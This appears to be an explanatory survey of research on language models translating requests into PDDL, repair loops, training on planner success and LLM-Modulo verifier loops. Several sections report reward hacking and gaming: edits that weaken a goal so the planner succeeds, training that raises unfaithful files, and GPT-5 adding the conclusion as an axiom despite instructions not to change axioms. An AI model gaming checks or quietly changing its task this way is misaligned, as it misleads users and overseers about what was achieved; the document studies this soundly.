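The rover's file could have included the missing instruction, but some requests can't be translated correctly into PDDL. This is because a PDDL goal is normally a condition on the final state, and it can mention only the facts and quantities in the domain file.

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports this problem in video game testing, where testers describe in English what should happen in the game. Employees of the researchers' company, Filuta AI, wrote 90 goals for eight domains, and more than half came from people with no PDDL experience. The researchers judged that 45 of the goals could not be expressed with the domain file and objects provided.

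One goal on the list was to eliminate an opponent with a shotgun. The domain file for this shooting game covers weapons, ammunition and health, so the final state shows that the opponent is dead but not how it happened. If a model translated only the part about the opponent's death, the planner could choose a pistol. An expert could solve this by adding a fact that records which weapon was used. Other goals are harder to accommodate, such as checking that a rifleman takes longer to destroy a tank than a rocket launcher does. This requires comparing two courses of events, so no single final state can satisfy it.

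The correct response in such cases is to decline. Balyo and colleagues tested six models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They told the models to explain the problem if a goal could not be expressed, and listed possible reasons in the prompt. When an earlier version of the prompt omitted those reasons, models often wrote a goal anyway. With the reasons included, between 92% and 96% of the responses were correct, but every model still wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests. The task was easier than in LLM+P because the models had to write only the goal.

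Even experts may disagree about what counts as a translation. Balyo and colleagues classed "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible. A goal can state the amount, but "as fast as possible" would require a separate instruction to minimise time or cost, which the models were not supposed to write.

LLM+P has no step for declining a request, so GPT-4 has to produce a problem file. If GPT-4 leaves out the part of the request that PDDL cannot express, the remaining problem may well be solvable.

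### Short requests that need very long files

People often describe large tasks briefly. A warehouse manager might refer to "the first 10,000 carts", but a PDDL file would need at least one entry for each cart. Most benchmarks avoid this problem because their descriptions contain roughly one phrase for every line of PDDL.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, first measured how well models handle long files when the description is equally long. Gemini 3 Flash correctly translated every Blocksworld problem, with up to 100 blocks, while its accuracy in direct planning had already fallen to 20% or less at 30 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, translated 30% of the 100-block problems correctly, and 100% when it translated one sentence at a time. Its errors were therefore due to the length of the task, not the difficulty of any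 single line.

Splitting the text into sentences does not help when one sentence stands for thousands of facts. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues asked the model to write a short Python program that generates the problem file. They created 270 problems in four domains, whose descriptions stay about the same length as the problem grows. In one domain, the user wants to serve a sandwich to each of up to 100 children. When models translated the descriptions directly, they often became less accurate as the number of objects increased. When they wrote programs instead, the strongest models produced correct files at every size, and weaker ones improved.

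The program plays a similar role to the handwritten rules in TIC, except that the language model writes a new program for each problem. A mistake in a program can affect many facts at once. Jiang and colleagues examined a sample of Qwen2.5-Coder's errors in the sandwich domain and found that all of them were in the loop that assigns children to tables. The resulting file would look orderly and could easily be solvable, but the sandwiches would go to the wrong tables.

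The planner often crashed on problems of this size, so Jiang and colleagues checked whether each file exactly matched the reference. They may therefore have counted some acceptable files as wrong. Even a correct file for a very large problem may not get the user a plan, because the planner may crash on it.

### PDDL is not always the best language for the task

A task is also harder to translate faithfully into a formal language that suits it badly. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares PDDL 2.1 with CP-SAT, a general constraint solver, on tasks in which actions take different amounts of time and some can happen in parallel, as when cooking a meal. CP-SAT takes variables, such as starting times, and conditions on them, and looks for values that satisfy every condition.

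The largest test has 600 tasks, each with 5 to 100 actions. A plan counts as correct only if it includes every action, respects the required order and takes the shortest possible total time. The table gives average results for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | 5 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 96% | 5% |
| Translation into PDDL 2.1 | 13% | 0% |
| Translation for CP-SAT | over 97% | 83% |

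Given the same descriptions, the same models almost always failed when they wrote PDDL 2.1 but had a high success rate when they wrote for CP-SAT. This is probably because the two differ in how they express that the sauce must be ready before the pasta goes in. In CP-SAT, this is one condition, that the second action starts no earlier than the first ends. In PDDL 2.1, the first action needs an effect that records its completion, the second needs a matching precondition, and the goal has to list every action that must be complete at the end. The model has to keep all of these consistent across two files.

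The PDDL 2.1 translations contained only about 10% of the required ordering conditions and 1% of the goals. The planner can leave out an action that is missing from the goal if nothing else depends on it. The total time was correct more often than the plan, so a user who checked only the time could have been misled.

This result favours CP-SAT for scheduling, which is a narrower task than planning. The descriptions of these 600 tasks list every action, each action must happen exactly once, and the solver only decides when. Classical planners also have to decide which actions are necessary. On ten kitchen tasks from the existing Robotouille benchmark, which required the system to track a simulated robot's surroundings, PDDL 2.1 led to the correct total time in 17.5% of cases and CP-SAT in none. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of those failures to details of the simulator. On their own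 kitchen tasks, which left out those details, CP-SAT produced a correct plan 98.8% of the time.

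## What happens when solver success is the feedback

When a planner rejects a file, the language model can use the error message to try again. Many newer systems therefore run the translation as a repair loop:

1. The language model writes the PDDL.
2. A parser checks the grammar, and a planner searches for a plan.
3. If either step fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which edits the files.
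4. The loop ends when the planner finds a plan or the system runs out of attempts.

Developers can also train the model by rewarding it for every file that the planner can solve. Both methods treat a solvable file as a success, whether or not it is faithful.

### Repairing the two-block problem

Suppose the model omits the fact that blue is on the table. The initial state is then `(on red blue) (clear red) (hand-empty)`, and the goal is still `(on blue red)`. The file parses. The planner can unstack red and put it down, but it cannot pick up blue, because `pick-up` requires the block to be on the table. It exhausts the three reachable states and reports that no plan exists.

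Several edits would make this message go away:

| Edit | Result from the planner | On the real table |
|---|---|---|
| Add `(on-table blue)` to the initial state | the correct four steps | blue ends up on red |
| Change the goal to `(clear blue)` | one step, unstack red from blue | red stays in the hand |
| Add `(on blue red)` to the initial state | empty plan | nothing moves |
| Delete `(on-table ?x)` from the preconditions of `pick-up` | the correct four steps | blue ends up on red, but the domain file is now wrong for later tasks |

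The planner accepts all four edits, but only the first is a faithful repair. The planner's input is the formal text without the user's request, so it cannot detect that `(clear blue)` is not what the user wanted. This change to the goal is an example of specification drift, in which an edit makes the formal problem easier to solve but no longer faithful to the request.

Parser errors are less risky as feedback. A message about a missing bracket points to a particular line, and the obvious correction doesn't change the meaning. A failed search gives much less information about what is wrong, so the model has to guess.

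An error that only makes the problem easier, such as a missing precondition, never triggers a repair. A bad repair can replace an error that blocks every plan with one that allows wrong plans.

### What repair systems gain

*PDDLCoder*, by Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), works much like a coding agent. The language model receives an English description and the names and parameters of the actions, and it writes both PDDL files. It can then edit the files, check their syntax or run Fast Downward, in any order, for up to 50 steps. It can also request a review of the plan from another language model call, which is given the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that break the rules of the task.

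Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four domains, using the model DeepSeek v4 Flash. They ran each finished plan in a simulator that the system could not use while writing the files. This is a stricter test than solvability, although it checks only one plan per file. They also removed some of the tools to see what each contributed:

| Feedback available to the model | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
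|---|---|---|---|
| File editing tools only | 19 | 19 | 68 |
| Also syntax checks and the planner | 5 | 28 | 73 |
| Also the review of the plan | 2 | 9 | 95 |

With feedback from the syntax checks and the planner, the system found plans for 14 more problems, but the number of working plans rose by only five, while the number of failing plans rose by nine. The review, which compares the plan with the English description, then removed most of the failures. It helped most in a domain where a robot arm sorts rings onto pegs. There, the model often wrote rules that let the arm take a ring from underneath another.

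Without the review, the system did no better than direct planning, which solved 79 problems with the same model. Laule and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance. How well the review works also depends on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, 31 plans still failed in the simulator.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a repair much like the one for the missing table fact. In a Logistics problem, the model leaves out the connection between two locations, so the truck cannot move. The planner's feedback leads the model to add the missing fact.

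In one study, small models were first trained on correct translations and then allowed up to five repairs per task. For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share of parseable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and repair added 0.6 percentage points. The largest gain from repair was 7.9 points, for GPT-OSS-20B, which training had made worse.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the resulting plans with plans for the reference files. Agreement rose roughly as much as solvability, so there is little sign that these repairs changed the tasks. The models had less opportunity to change them because they worked with existing domain files and were told to make only minimal edits.

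*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a third system, in which one language model chooses which specialised agent makes the next repair. With GPT-4o, this system solved 43.7% of the Floortile tasks, while LLM+P with GPT-4 had solved none. With GPT-5.4, it solved every Logistics task in PlanBench, a set of planning tasks described in English, compared with 49% when GPT-5.4 solved them directly. The system did not improve Gemini 3 Flash's results, because that model already solved about 97% of the PlanBench tasks on its own.

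La Malfa and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, compare each plan with a reference answer. This tests more than solvability. However, when GPT-5-mini judged the same plans three times, the system's success rate in one domain varied by 10 percentage points. The instructions for choosing an agent warn against "lax goal conditions", so the designers knew about the risk of drift, but they did not measure how often it occurred.

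### Training a model on solver success

Repair loops leave the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the program gives unfaithful files high scores, the model may learn to write more of them.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, tried to avoid this without giving the model any correct PDDL to learn from. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write both the domain file and the problem file. The same model plays three roles, which share about 95% of its parameters:

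| Role | What it does | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | writes the first version of the files | b₀ + 0.3s |
| Judge | gives the first version a score s between 0 and 1 | a score close to b₀ |
| Editor | revises a failed version up to five times, using the planner's messages | b_T − 0.1T |

Here b₀ is 1 if Fast Downward solves the first version and 0 if it does not, and b_T is defined the same way for the final version, after T revisions. The model reads the user's description in every role, but no reward depends directly on whether the files match that description.

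In the two-block example, the Editor would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whether it added the missing fact or changed the goal to `(clear blue)`. If the Actor had written `(clear blue)` from the start, it would earn the full point from the planner. Only the Judge's score, which is at most 0.3, could give a faithful file a higher reward than an unfaithful one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four PlanBench domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, Gripper and Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with all the names disguised. They measured faithfulness by comparing the goal, objects and actions with a reference and running the plan in the reference model. They did not use the reference in training. The table gives averages over the four domains.

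| Method | Model | Solvable | Faithful | Unfaithful share of solvable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| LLM+P, up to six attempts | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Repair loop without training | GPT-4o | 54.3% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Repair loop without training | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Training on solver success only | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
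| Full system without the Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full system | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Zhang and colleagues call the last column drift. It counts every solvable but unfaithful file, including those that were wrong from the first attempt.

In the main comparison, the full system solved 70.8% of tasks and LLM+P solved 35.5%. But the LLM+P baseline used a different model, GPT-4o, with no training for the task and no repairs. It also failed every Gripper task, although the original LLM+P had found optimal plans for 95% of the tasks in a similar domain. The untrained repair loop with Qwen2.5-7B is a fairer comparison, because it used the same model as the full system and allowed the same number of planner calls. The full system's success rate was 21 percentage points higher than the loop's.

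The model trained on solver success alone wrote slightly more solvable files than Qwen2.5-7B under LLM+P but no more faithful ones, and the unfaithful share rose from 22% to 36%. Weakened goals, such as `(clear blue)` in the example, were the most common fault, accounting for 38% of the unfaithful files. In the full system, weakened goals accounted for only 19%, and most of the remaining faults were in action definitions.

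The table suggests that most of the difference came from the Judge, but the paper gives conflicting figures for performance without it. In one table, the version without the Judge wrote faithful files for 13% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks. In another, the Actor and Editor without the Judge solved none of them.

### What the Judge's score can guarantee

The Judge learns only from the planner's results, so Zhang and colleagues try to show mathematically that its score also says something about correctness. Let B be 1 if the planner solves a file, C be 1 if the file is correct for the user's task, and s be the Judge's score. For any file,

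|s − C| ≤ |s − B| + |B − C|

Averaged over the files that the model writes, this gives

average of |s − C| ≤ δ + ε

where δ is the largest possible gap between the Judge's score and the planner's result, and ε is an upper limit on how often that result disagrees with correctness. If the Judge predicts the planner well and the planner's success usually means that the file is correct, the Judge's score is a good guide to correctness.

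The bound is valid, but it assumes that ε is below one half. Nothing in the Judge's training limits ε, and measuring it requires a reference. Zhang and colleagues support the assumption by citing Huang and Zhang's experiments, where they say the gap between solvable files and correct plans was typically well below 10 percentage points. In Logistics with natural descriptions, however, DeepSeek-R1's gap was 42 points. The gap can also change during training, as the model learns to write different files.

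In their own tests, the Judge did better than its training would suggest. Across 3,110 files, its average score was 0.76 for faithful files, 0.48 for solvable but unfaithful ones and 0.19 for unsolvable ones. If the planner could solve both a faithful file and an unfaithful one, the Judge would score the faithful one higher about 89% of the time.

This is surprising, because the Judge's target was 1 for both. Zhang and colleagues think the Judge detected structural signs of quality. Perhaps unfaithful files often resemble files that fail. But a Judge that predicted the planner perfectly would score every solvable file 1, so its scores would no longer distinguish faithful files from unfaithful ones.

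The same scores make the bound almost useless here. If solvable but unfaithful files score 0.48 on average, at least one scores 0.52 or more below the planner's result of 1, so δ is at least 0.52. A judge that always output 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.5. The evidence for the Judge is therefore its record in these four domains, which doesn't guarantee that a new file is faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that sharing parameters between the roles leaves the Actor fewer ways to raise its reward without writing more correct files. They assume that almost any change to the Actor that did this would also affect the Judge or the Editor. But those roles learn from the planner's results too, so training them does not necessarily make the files match what the user meant. When the researchers used three separate models, the system solved no Mystery Blocksworld tasks. This failure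 does little to support the argument, because separate models that exploited the reward would probably have produced many solvable but unfaithful files.

### Evidence that models often admit failure

Language models do not always take such shortcuts when they can. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for them in logic problems written for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Given premises and a conclusion in English, a model had to translate the premises into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then try to prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean checks the proof but not the translation, so a model could cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

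The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. In one experiment, the researchers told the model which answer to prove and ran every problem twice, with opposite answers. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation should allow at most one of the two proofs. Some runs also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models could revise their work up to three times after error messages from Lean, much as in a repair loop.

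The models usually admitted failure when they could not find a proof. They gave up in 40% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. On the larger problem set, which had 203 problems, each model proved both answers for only 7 to 11 problems, and most of those had errors in the original question. Kim and colleagues found no systematic exploitation but caution that their checks could miss subtle mistranslations.

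The results were worse when the work was split into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove, then received them back with instructions to supply a proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after failed attempts at a proof.

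DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still gave "uncertain" as its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise in the same form as the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this would make the proof trivial. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's change but not DeepSeek-R1's error, which was already present in the first stage.

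The two-stage design may have encouraged these additions. The model had to return a complete proof but could not correct a faulty translation. In the single-stage experiments, it could report failure instead. PDDL repair loops usually lack that option and continue until the planner finds a plan or the attempts run out.

Kim and colleagues also tested the models without further training, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained theirs. A model that readily admits failure might stop doing so if training rewarded only files the planner could solve, since admitting failure would get no reward and a solvable file with a weakened goal would get full reward.

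## LLM-Modulo: the language model proposes, verifiers check

In LLM+P, the language model writes the problem description and a planner chooses the actions. In LLM-Modulo, the language model writes a complete plan and other programs check it. If the plan fails, the errors they find are sent back to the model, which writes a new plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed this design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* as a general way to get reliable plans from language models.

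### How the loop works

1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A reformulator, usually the language model again, converts the plan into a format that the critics can read.
3. Each critic checks one aspect of the plan and either accepts it or reports a fault.
4. If the strict critics all accept the plan, the system can return it.
5. Otherwise, a controller merges the complaints into a new prompt, called a backprompt, and the language model writes another candidate.

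The loop stops when a plan passes or when the system reaches a fixed number of rounds, often 10 or 15.

Strict critics are verifiers, which might check a plan's preconditions, timing or budget. For PDDL problems the verifier can be VAL, and for other tasks it can be a simulator that runs the plan. Style critics judge softer qualities, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences or is easy to understand. A language model can serve as a style critic because the plan's correctness does not depend on that judgment.

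For the two blocks, with red on blue at the start, the loop might run like this:

| Round | Candidate plan | VAL's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up blue, stack blue on red | rejected: blue is not clear |
| 2 | unstack red from blue, pick up blue, stack blue on red | rejected: the hand is not empty when it has to pick up blue |
| 3 | unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up blue, stack blue on red | accepted |

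A style critic could also object to unnecessary steps that VAL would accept, such as putting red down twice.

A critic can reject the plan without explanation, report one fault, or report every fault. It can also suggest a better sequence of actions for part of the plan, which may require a small planner inside the critic. The controller can pass the feedback on unchanged, have a language model summarise it, or request a very different plan if the candidates are all alike.

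### Where people take part

Kambhampati and colleagues give people two jobs. An expert works with the language model once per domain to write the domain model that the verifiers use, such as a PDDL domain file. The user helps fill in anything missing from the request once per problem. People do not judge individual candidate plans.

Relying on a person to check the model's answers and prompt it again can take a long time, since a difficult problem may need many rounds. It also risks the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious signals from its questioners. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that a person who knows what a correct answer looks like can unintentionally steer a language model towards it. The model then gets credit for the person's reasoning, and the method fails when the person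 doesn't know the answer.

People can also miss faults in a plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a user study in which 48 people worked on a Blocksworld problem with a plan suggested by GPT-4, and 49 worked on one without help. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three people mistook an incorrect suggestion for a correct one, and two of them submitted it as their answer.

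### The argument for proposing and checking

The case for LLM-Modulo starts from the claim that language models cannot plan on their own. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 one worked example and had it plan directly. It solved 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems, 14% of the Logistics problems and 4.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, where misleading names replace the usual ones. In a separate test, 39 of 50 people solved a Blocksworld problem.

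Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with ordinary names but only 1 of 600 with misleading names, although the renaming makes no difference to a planner. This suggested to the researchers that GPT-4 was recalling similar plans rather than working one out. Kambhampati and colleagues add that a language model spends a constant amount of time on each word, however hard the problem is, so it cannot be doing a real search. This argument is weaker for reasoning models, which can write more intermediate steps for harder problems, and results from newer models have since cast doubt on the claim that language models can't plan.

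A model that often gets the details wrong may still have useful ideas. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. They compared the number of search steps LPG needed with the number it needed when it started from nothing or from a random plan:

| Domain | Empty plan | Random plan | GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
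| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

LPG needed much less searching when it started from GPT-4's plans instead of an empty plan and the names were ordinary, but GPT-4's plans gave no benefit when the names were misleading. LPG's final plans also tended to be longer when it started from GPT-4's plans, averaging 10.8 actions in Blocksworld compared with 8.5 from an empty plan.

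All of this could also support a design like LLM+P, in which a planner does the search. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer verifiers partly because they are easier to combine. If one program checks the budget and another checks the flight times, a plan that passes both satisfies both requirements. Two solvers are harder to combine, because the cheapest itinerary one finds may violate the other's constraints. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the verifiers to the specialists in NASA mission planning, who each confirm that they have no objection to a plan from their own point of view.

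Their other reason is that a system that only translates is limited to what its solver can express and search. With the shooting game's domain file, for example, no PDDL goal could require the player to use a shotgun, but a critic that reads the whole plan could check which weapon the player fires.

### Why the model did not check its own plans

The loop needs separate verifiers because language models cannot be relied on to check plans. Many researchers expected otherwise, because checking a solution is often computationally easier than finding one. Kambhampati replies that this comparison applies to programs that carry out the computation. If a model answers by recalling similar text, it has no particular reason to be better at checking plans than at finding them.

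*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 on its first try, 55 when it criticised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when VAL checked the plans instead. As a critic, GPT-4 accepted almost every plan, including 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid.

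*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the experiment to Mystery Blocksworld and two puzzles. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In the Game of 24, it must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, again with 100 problems per task and up to 15 rounds. The external program reported the first error it found.

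| Task | Single try | GPT-4 as its own critic | External program as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 |

Self-criticism made the results worse in three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It was more balanced in ordinary Blocksworld, where it wrongly accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans. This rate is much lower than the earlier 38 out of 45, probably because that count covered only final plans. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 accepts a plan, so its mistaken approvals are overrepresented among final plans.

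These findings come from GPT-4 and the prompts of the time, and there were exceptions. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging an answer, its accuracy as a checker in the Game of 24 rose from 87% to 99%. The self-critical loop then solved 32% of the puzzles, close to the 38% solved when an external program did the checking. The same instruction did not help the Blocksworld loop, which solved 53%.

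Later models did better at self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the model the definition of every action and told it to check each action's preconditions and work out the resulting state in turn. They used VAL only to score the final plans, with no external verifier in the loop. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to its result with a perfect verifier.

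Self-criticism raised the score only from 18.9% to 32.8% in a harder version of Logistics, and it did not help Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, in Blocksworld. Still, the general claim that language models can't improve their plans by criticising them no longer holds. A separate verifier remains useful because even an accurate self-critic can approve an invalid plan.

### What the verifiers guarantee and what depends on the model

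LLM-Modulo gets its soundness from the strict critics. If the system returns only plans that all of them accept, and none of them accepts a plan that breaks its rule, every returned plan satisfies all the rules. This is true however bad the language model is. The system would still be sound if a program that wrote random actions replaced the model, though it would hardly ever return a plan.

Completeness depends on the language model proposing a valid plan before the rounds run out. Verifiers can reduce completeness by rejecting valid plans, as GPT-4 did with valid colourings when it was the verifier for graph colouring.

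Users therefore learn little about a problem from an unsuccessful LLM-Modulo run. Even after a thousand rounds, the model may have missed a plan that exists, whereas a complete planner that has searched every reachable state has shown that there is none.

### How much do repeated tries help?

Suppose the model has the same chance p of writing a valid plan on every try, and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

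1 − (1 − p)^k

Even a weak model would then become reliable quite quickly. With p = 0.2, for example, 15 tries would succeed 96% of the time.

The best-known results for LLM-Modulo come from an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues that used only problems GPT-4 had already failed. They took 50 failures each from Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld. With feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 41, 35 and 5 of them within 15 rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues report these results as 82%, 70% and about 10%, but these are not success rates over all problems in each domain.

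GPT-4's single-try success rate on these problems is zero because they were selected from the ones it failed on the first try. With p = 0, the formula predicts that GPT-4 will never solve any of them. Repeating the same prompt would have been nearly useless, because the researchers ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, where it should give almost the same answer each time. GPT-4 succeeded because each new prompt included the errors VAL found in the previous plan. The successful Blocksworld runs needed only 3.7 rounds of feedback on average.

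The 34.3%, 14% and 4.3% success rates come from the full set of problems, so it would also be wrong to use them as p for the failures alone. But they allow a rough estimate for the full set. If the 50 failures were typical, the overall success rate is the share solved on the first try plus the share solved later. In Blocksworld, this gives 34.3% + 0.82 × 65.7%, or about 88%. The last column shows the formula's prediction for 16 independent tries, the first plus 15 more.

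| Domain | First try | Estimate after 15 rounds of feedback | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 88% | over 99% |
| Logistics | 14% | 74% | 91% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 14% | 51% |

Stechly and colleagues ran a cleaner test because they measured single and repeated tries on the same 100 problems. In the repeated tries, GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, without feedback or a record of its earlier answers. The external program only determined when to stop.

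| Task | Single try | 15 tries | Formula for 15 | 25 tries | Formula for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 68% | over 99% | 72% | over 99% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 9% | 46% | 14% | 64% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 40% | 93% | 44% | 99% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 28% | 54% | 42% | 72% |

The formula greatly overestimates success in every row, probably mainly because some problems are much harder for the model than others. If GPT-4 always solved 40 of the 100 problems and never solved the other 60, its average success rate would be 40%, but it would still have solved only 40 problems after a million tries. Real problems don't divide so neatly, but the model still solves the easy ones early and spends its remaining tries on problems where its chance of success is much lower than the average.

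In Blocksworld, GPT-4 had 32 problems still unsolved after 15 tries, and the number solved with 25 tries is only four higher. If the two results are comparable, its chance of solving each remaining problem was a little over 1% per try, compared with 40% at the start.

With feedback, the model sees its earlier plans, so it may correct a mistake or repeat it. In Blocksworld, the success rate was 87% when the feedback identified the first error, 60% when it indicated only that the plan was wrong, and 68% with 15 tries and no feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier. This fits the other three tasks better than Blocksworld, where identifying the error clearly helped.

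### Travel plans, meetings and calendars

LLM-Modulo would be more useful in domains that, unlike Blocksworld, don't already have a perfect PDDL model. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tests it on Travel Planner, a benchmark of travel requests in ordinary English. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person, with a budget of $1,400. The prompt includes all the available flights, restaurants and rooms, so the language model doesn't have to look anything up.

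One critic checks the itinerary's format. Others check explicit requirements, such as the budget and room type, or common-sense ones, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate on 180 requests rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 0% to 5%.

The critics worked best together. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate was 1.1% with only the format critic, 1.6% with only the critics for explicit requirements, and 2.8% with only the common-sense critics. These percentages represent between two and five itineraries, so their order means little, but it makes sense that the model rarely satisfies a requirement that no critic checks.

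*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that added three tasks from the Natural Plan benchmark. In trip planning, the model arranges a route through up to ten cities using direct flights. In meeting planning, it tries to schedule meetings with as many friends as possible in different places, and in calendar scheduling it looks for a time when everyone is free. The table shows the success rates for a single try and for LLM-Modulo with ten rounds.

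| Task | Problems | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 180 | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every model improved on every task, but the hardest problems remained difficult. For trips through ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 correct routes out of 200 to 15. For meetings with ten people, it went from 11 correct plans out of 100 to 32.

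GPT-4o's trip-planning result is unusual because it exceeds what independent tries could achieve. With a single-try success rate of 3.4%, the formula gives about 30% for ten tries, and less if some problems are harder than others. GPT-4o reached 40%, so its later tries must have been better than its first. It also started below the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that many of its first answers had a fault that was easy to correct once a critic pointed it out.

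Gundawar and colleagues also tried several changes to the loop. In calendar scheduling, having GPT-4o-mini write several candidates per round raised its success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. In Travel Planner, they had the program delete any room a critic had ruled out, so the model could not choose it again. This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36%, which suggests that the model had been wasting many tries on choices that could never work.

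In these experiments, the critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code. The experiments therefore compared a model that answers once with a model that can check its answers against the scoring code up to ten times. This fairly represents how LLM-Modulo works when an exact checker exists, but the results do not show how well it would do with a checker that someone had to write from scratch.

The checks can also be narrower than the task. The meeting-planning critic checks that each meeting is feasible, but not that the user meets as many friends as possible. In one Travel Planner example, the critics flagged a room because its minimum stay was too long. They did not flag its location, although the trip was to Myrtle Beach and the room was described as next to the Pratt Institute, which is in Brooklyn.

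For a traveller, the most important difference may be that LLM-Modulo withholds any itinerary that fails a check, while a model that plans directly gives an itinerary every time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned directly, more than 95% of its itineraries were wrong. With LLM-Modulo, about three quarters of requests would get no plan, but the rest would get one that passes every check.

### Why not use a planner?

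Fast Downward could find a plan from the two PDDL files that VAL needs, without suggestions from a language model. It is therefore unclear why anyone would use LLM-Modulo where a formal model already exists.

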